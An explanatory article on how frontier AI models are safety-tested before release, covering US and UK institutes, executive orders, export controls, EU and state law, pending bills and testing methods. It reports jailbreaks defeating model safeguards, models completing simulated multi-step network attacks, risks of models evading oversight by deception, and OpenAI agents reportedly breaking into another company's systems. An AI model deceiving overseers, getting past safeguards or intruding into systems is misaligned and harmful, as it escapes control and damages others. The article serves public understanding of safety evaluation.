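# Safety testing of frontier AI models before release: how reviews work, how long they take and who takes part

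## What is pre-release safety testing, and how did it begin?

Pre-release safety testing, often called pre-deployment testing in the field, checks an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak protections before the public or paying customers can use it. The company that builds a model runs its own tests. Since 2024, government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom and a few independent organisations have also tested some of the most capable models. The US government gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers.

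### The basic terms

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a definition at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrower systems with harmful abilities.

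A definition that changes with the technology is hard to write into a rule. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), addressed this in two ways. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training) and partly by ability at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until officials could work out a better threshold, it also set one of more than 10²⁶ operations used in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The amount of computation is easy to check but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is.

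Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Users can often get around them with a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model answer a request it should refuse. Testers therefore want to know what the model can do without safeguards and how much effort it takes to get past them. Both matter because strong safeguards may make a model with dangerous abilities acceptable, while a model with little to offer an attacker may be harmless even if its safeguards are weak. Biden's order based its definition on ability, so a model met it even if its developer released it with safeguards.

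Many tests let the model act as well as answer questions. Testers give it software tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and leave it to work through many steps by itself. They do this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme that lets firms try products under supervision or relaxed rules. It is different from a technical sandbox, which restricts what a model can do. American readers are especially likely to confuse the two because of the SANDBOX Act, a federal measure that the Center for American Progress criticized as a mechanism for broad deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026). That argument is about waiving rules, not about whether a test environment is secure.

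### Who does the testing

The developer tests a model first and knows the most about it. Its staff can examine the model during training, use methods they share with nobody else, and fix what they find. One such advantage appears in the documentation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had "internal research techniques" for getting answers out of the model without refusals, as a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, pointed out. The weakness of a developer's own testing is that the people who judge the model work for the company that wants to sell it.

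A developer may also pay a contractor, such as a security firm or a group of biologists, to test a model. Contractors bring specialist skill and an outside perspective, but the developer chooses the questions and, unless the contract says otherwise, can decide how much of the results to share with others.

An independent third party reaches conclusions that the developer does not control. METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, has served as a third-party assessor several times. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names it as the independent assessor of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. This independence is limited because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model until the developer grants access.

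A realistic test of whether a model could help build a weapon may depend on secret information that governments will not give to a private firm. The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. Competing companies all give CAISI early access to unreleased models that they would not show one another, so its staff can also put the same questions to each company's models.

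Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these tests. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American and British institutes tested the model together, but the British institute published none of its biological findings. Readers could see only the American ones.

### Why testers want the model before release

The case for testing before release is clearest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or stop a determined user from removing the safeguards through further training. A test done after release can therefore only warn people about the model's risks.

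Problems are easier to fix after release in a hosted model, which runs on the machines of its developer or a cloud provider and is used over the internet, because the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. But many people get access on launch day, and some will start looking for jailbreaks immediately. If testers find a dangerous ability a week after launch, any user could already have found it.

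Models still need testing after release. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the Bletchley summit, governments and companies called for assessment both before and after deployment. The post on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives a practical reason to continue testing after deployment: users have far more time than an evaluator, and they will have techniques for drawing out a model's abilities that did not exist during the evaluation. A tester with limited access could miss a dangerous ability that users later find.

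### Which dangers they look for

Most testing effort goes into cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The definition in the Federal Register text of Biden's order covers models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that automatically find and exploit software flaws against a wide range of targets, and models that escape human control or oversight by deception. The governments at Bletchley had much the same worries, distinguishing deliberate misuse from unintended failures of control and singling out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

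Cyber and biological tests are hard to interpret because the skills they measure are dual use. A model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and criminals who exploit them. A high score therefore measures capability, and testers still have to judge who is likely to use the model and how.

The U.S. government has been less consistent about including loss of control among the risks to test for. In its June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which set out CAISI's job, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It did not mention models that evade human oversight. The examples were not meant as a complete list, so the statement changed the emphasis but did not prohibit testing for loss of control.

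### From Bletchley to the June 2026 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Under the Defense Production Act, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights, and the results of their own red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

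The idea that governments should ensure outsiders test AI models came from the Bletchley summit. On 2 November 2023, ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China had joined the wider declaration but was not part of this group. The participants accepted that developers must test their own models, and governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring external evaluations too. The UK government described this as a move away from relying solely on companies to judge safety. It also launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute), whose first milestone was to be ready for the models due in 2024. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, following Biden's order.

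In a memorandum of 1 April 2024, summarised in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned a shared approach to evaluations and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. By June, UK AISI had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the US institute its own access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these agreements the first of their kind.

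The first joint results followed that autumn. The US and UK institutes ran separate but complementary tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published a summary on 19 November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had never before shared results of parallel testing.

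The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best of the older models the US institute used for comparison. That gap is a single challenge, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found a success rate of 36% on "apprentice" level tasks, compared with 29% for the best reference model. In a test of improving machine-learning models, where 100% was the best human result, the average score was 57%, up from 48%. In biology, the model mostly performed well below human experts when it worked alone, but it sometimes exceeded them when testers gave it bioinformatics tools.

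In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards on the version of the model that the US institute tested. UK AISI could routinely get past the safeguards using public and private jailbreaks. Both institutes considered this consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and they called their findings preliminary because time and resources had been limited. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a second joint exercise. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024.

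Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). This ended the instruction that developers report their test results, but the voluntary agreements remained in place. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI (it was renamed again, as CAISSI, by November 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security", but he kept voluntary agreements and model evaluations among the centre's tasks. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, judged that the centre's core function had stayed largely the same, which seems right for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

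Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from general release changed the politics. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had reportedly found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Less than eighteen months earlier, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed two thirds of a set of public exercises.

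The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the project included $100 million in usage credits. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the invite-only release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced restricted access for some cloud customers. Release now happened in stages, so "before release" could mean before the first partners got access or before the general public did.

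On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms. The Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first, and noted that it came a day after reports of a possible executive order on models and cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware wrote that Mythos had reportedly prompted the possible order. It also said that all five major American frontier developers were now taking part, though its count excludes Meta, which had attended the Bletchley session.

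CAISI said that by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. This total appears to include tests done both before and after release, since NIST gave it straight after describing both kinds and said only that it included some models that remained unreleased. The Decoder also interpreted the figure this way in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework for government review of models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before the models went to other trusted partners. The order's review provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing.

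## Must developers submit a model, and can a review stop its release?

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to submit a model to the government before release, and the June 2026 order does not let officials block a launch. But that month the government used export controls against two Anthropic models that were already public, and Anthropic took them offline. The White House also persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. A bill in Congress would give the government a say before release. The European Union has binding rules and can order a model off its market.

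### The terms of the June 2026 order

Section 3 of the order sets up the review. According to the text the White House published, three agencies had 60 days to put it in place: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is the military's signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

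These agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still examine it under its separate agreements with developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the threshold is secret.

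The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask officials whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give officials up to 30 days of early access and can help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the shorter access period the only substantive difference between the two versions.

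Handing over an unreleased model exposes a company's valuable secrets, so the order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, limits on how officials may use and disclose what they receive, and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or misuses the model). However, it calls only for "appropriate" requirements and leaves the details for later. Under Section 5, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. Ropes & Gray advised companies to study the terms carefully before opting in.

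The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and Section 3 has no provision for what happens if the government finds something alarming. Under the order, a developer that learns of such a finding in the third week can still release the model in the fourth.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The White House repeated the point in a fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down" approach.

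This clause stops officials from using section 3 to license models, but it does not remove the powers agencies hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Officials could run a voluntary review under section 3 and then use a different law to act on what they learned.

### The unpublished August 2026 framework

The agencies finished the framework around the start of August, and the White House went through it with companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House would share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The text was still confidential in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

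Outsiders know about the framework mainly through people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that taking part is voluntary, as the order requires. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. A mix of administration officials would run the review, rather than a single agency.

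Nolan also passed on a report that the developer's own employees would have limited access to a model during the review. If that is right, volunteering for a review would hinder a company's work, because developers use their unreleased models internally.

The secrecy makes it harder to judge how voluntary the scheme is. Section 3(c) is public, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework attaches conditions to taking part, such as a promise not to release the model until the review ends. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the text, and Tim Harper of the group told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Conner asked whether the framework stops a developer from sharing its model with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to UK AISI, which relies on American companies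 for access.

### Could the president make reviews compulsory?

Without a new law, developers probably don't have to submit a model, and a review probably can't stop its release, according to Ball and Frazier (2026) in *Kicking the Tires*. They published it on 5 May, four weeks before Trump signed the order, when newspapers were reporting that the administration might create a "review system" for frontier models. Ball was the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and later accepted a job at OpenAI.

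Ball and Frazier considered three laws that a president might use. They quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934. Using either to make American companies submit to a review would require a stretched reading that courts would probably reject.

Ball and Frazier gave more attention to the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the reporting duties in Biden's order. Title I lets the president direct companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders. Title III offers loans and grants to increase production of critical goods. Title VII comes closest to supporting a mandatory model review, because it includes a power to gather information from industry. But the government normally uses that power to look for weak points in supply chains, for example by inspecting a company's books and records. Ball and Frazier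 did not think the government could use it to make a company hand over a model for vetting.

This argument is convincing against compulsory access to models but less so against a duty to report, since asking a company for its own test results is much closer to ordinary information gathering. Their shortlist also left out export control law, which the administration used against Anthropic the following month. Export controls are poorly suited to making a company submit a model for testing, but they can make it very hard to keep a model on the market.

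Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative in which the review would not stop a model's release. Developers would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical infrastructure, it would tell CISA, whose director could decide that a "significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. That decision would unlock an existing fund to help public bodies and companies find and fix their weaknesses before the launch.

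They expected companies to agree because the alternatives were worse. A developer that skipped testing would get the blame if criminals then used its model in a wave of attacks, and a working voluntary scheme might persuade Congress not to pass a mandatory one. Even the case for voluntary review therefore depends on companies feeling some pressure to take part.

### How a voluntary review can become hard to refuse

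Lawyers who read the order in June expected that pressure to grow. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry has joined. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the normal practice of similar companies is evidence of what counts as reasonable. If every large developer but one submitted its models for review, and criminals used the remaining developer's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would bring up the missing review. Ropes & Gray's warning is a prediction about how courts might behave, and the scheme is only a few months old.

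Concern about their reputation could push developers to take part sooner than court action would. Ropes & Gray expected companies that stayed out to face informal pressure as their competitors signed up. Customers may also come to prefer models the government has reviewed, a worry Nolan found among companies whose open models seem to fall outside the framework.

Government purchasing is another source of pressure. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to companies selling to the state but could shape what other buyers expect. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), a presidential memorandum from that month requires federal agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. The memorandum doesn't cover pre-release testing, but a company with large federal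 contracts would have it in mind when officials asked for early access to a model.

Davis Wright Tremaine said officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. A developer that wants to launch on time has a strong incentive to make whatever changes the reviewers suggest. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and that it might be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

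The order's text gives these critics little support, since it contains no penalty for developers that don't participate. Their best evidence is the administration's actions in June.

### Have reviews delayed any releases?

There is no clear public case of a review under the August 2026 framework delaying or stopping a model. In two cases before the framework existed, the government changed who could use a model and when.

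The more serious one involved Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. According to Lau and colleagues' reconstruction, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing access for everyone.

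The administration then imposed export controls, which restrict supply to foreigners. Anthropic said it could not block foreign users or its own foreign employees in real time, so it took both models offline worldwide. At first, White House officials reportedly wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak by then. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

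This was a recall, not a failed pre-release review, and Section 3 of the June 2026 order played no visible part in it. The legal basis is disputed. Four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary to demand an explanation, and a legal technology company with developers in Canada sued. The Commerce Department also reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Developers may now find it harder to refuse a "voluntary" request, because they know what happened to the company that did.

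The second case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the models, according to Lau and colleagues, but in late June it agreed to a White House request to release them only to a small group of organisations that the White House had vetted. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not the company's "preferred" method. The restricted access lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy, and Forlini dated the model's debut to 9 July.

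The government's request appears to have delayed wider access to GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. The reason is less clear. Lau and colleagues described the administration as limiting the release, while Forlini wrote only that the government had "worked closely" with OpenAI before the launch. None of these accounts identifies a test result that led to the request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it received the request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls or just returning.

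Other models went through some form of early access without reported trouble. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In early September Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive". He did not say, in the remarks CBS News reported, whether the review had affected the launch date.

CBS News also noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even admit that one took place. A company could postpone a launch by a few weeks because of something the reviewers found, and nobody outside would know. The lack of known delays is therefore only weak evidence that reviews don't cause them.

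### Binding rules in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluation, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so this is mainly a power to act against models already on the market.

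The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it also agree to have independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. They must also send the Commission a report on the model's risks by around the time the model goes on the market. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

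American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they launch a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require them to hire an outside evaluator or auditor, and no state official approves a model before release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

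New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act does not require developers to get approval before release either. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

A developer could release a model that worried many experts and still comply with the California and New York laws, as long as it had described the risks honestly and followed its own published framework. These laws make it easier for outsiders to criticise a launch, and for prosecutors to act if a company lied about its precautions.

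### The bills in Congress

Some support for letting governments block releases comes from the industry. Shortly after Trump signed the June 2026 order, Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing, with governments able to block high-risk deployments, according to Lau and colleagues. Two weeks later, the government acted against models made by his company, Anthropic. The company still accepted that governments should be able to stop unsafe deployments, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

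The American AI Security Act would create such a power. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how it would work. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing the model or after changing it substantially. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

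The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend that once by another 30 days. In general, the developer could then deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

That last rule protects companies from indefinite delays. But the law would work only if the NSA had enough staff, because a dangerous model would reach the public by default if reviewers were too busy to finish. The deadline could also pressure the NSA to recommend restrictions before it fully understood a model, since that would be safer than letting the time run out.

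Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot do the same job, and that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was meant to make sure companies could deploy AI safely, not to stop AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

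The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies on outside auditors instead of an intelligence agency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues on 23 July 2026. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents describing a model and its test results), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

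Under the bill, the government would license competing organisations to check whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for this approach, supports the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism suggests that the bill would allow emergency action but would not make an ordinary release wait for official permission.

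Federal rules under the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft from June that would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. If Congress passed a weak version, developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

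A third bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. House members unveiled the "kill switch" proposal in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The American AI Security Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits and disclosures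 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which probably helps Trahan's version more than the original. But Trump could veto a bill that makes review mandatory, and his own order includes a statement that it does not do so.

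### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises, on 29 September 2026. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies agreed that each should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for the possibility that a model will break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work. Each company should also bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members should oversee what both groups report.

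The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, which does not necessarily involve testing each new model before launch. The Accord does not name the auditors or set technical standards for their work.

The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set some deadlines. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal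 controls and "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

On this timetable, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts on 31 December may at first have little except the company's own rules to measure it against.

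## What do the testers do, step by step?

Testers agree with the developer on what to examine, receive a near-final version of the model, and build tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about. They run the model on each task several times, grade the attempts and tell the developer what they found. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers test it again. They may publish some of the results, often after the model is on sale.

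### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. To find out whether a model could break into a company's computers, testers build a practice network, tell the model to take it over and see how far it gets. They normally switch off the model's safeguards first, because a refusal would hide the ability.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get harmful help from a model. The testers act as attackers and try to make a model with safeguards answer requests it should refuse.

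Propensity tests measure whether a model acts harmfully when nobody has asked it to. Testers give the model a legitimate task that includes a chance to break the rules, then watch what it does. These tests matter even if safeguards stop everyone who tries to misuse the model, because a model with harmful tendencies could do damage while working for an honest user.

The same dangerous act can come up in all three. Testers might check whether a model can plant malicious code in a software project, whether a user can talk it into doing so, and whether it does so unprompted while pursuing some other goal.

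### Agreeing the scope and receiving the model

Outside testers can use the developer's own test results to decide where to look. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI, UK AISI and a private testing firm all published accounts of it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests in early August showed large gains in hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. UK AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September.

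Testers and developers have to agree on which dangers a review will cover and what access it requires. The joint American and British review of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 was broad, while UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 was much narrower. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute spent months testing whether people could get around the company's protections against biological misuse. The narrow scope left more time to find deep flaws, but the work could not show whether the products were safe in other ways.

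Developers are often still working on a model when testers receive it, so the public may get a different version. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved further into development. It had the same name but was clearly better at hacking. An early test can therefore understate what the finished model can do.

Safeguards may also change between the test and the release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI as saying that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's successor, and that OpenAI launched the model with tighter protections against high-risk cyber requests. Testers have to record exactly which version they used and test again if the changes are large enough.

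The testers also choose which protections to leave on. For capability tests, they may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed certain guardrails. The developer can also turn off the classifiers, the programs that filter inputs and outputs.

For safeguard tests, testers want the complete product with everything switched on, since that is what an attacker would face. Turning off some parts can also help them study the others individually. OpenAI did this for UK AISI and does something similar in its own tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its main jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. Those tests measured how well the model itself refuses, which is only one layer of the protection. The amount of this access that outside testers get varies a lot between developers and institutes.

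### Building a test of hacking ability

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes UK AISI's set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks in the institute's advanced set, and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%.

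A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to move from machine to machine and combine many skills. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public challenges the institute had been adapting were also too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. UK AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain.

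One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Counting steps lets the testers measure partial progress. A model that regularly reaches step 16 is much more capable than one that gets stuck at step 2, even if neither finishes.

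UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a different range focused on industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of that range, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

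UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's first report on GPT-5.5 put it at 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain a difference of one, but even a single success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack.

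The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because it had no defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones. The institute also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

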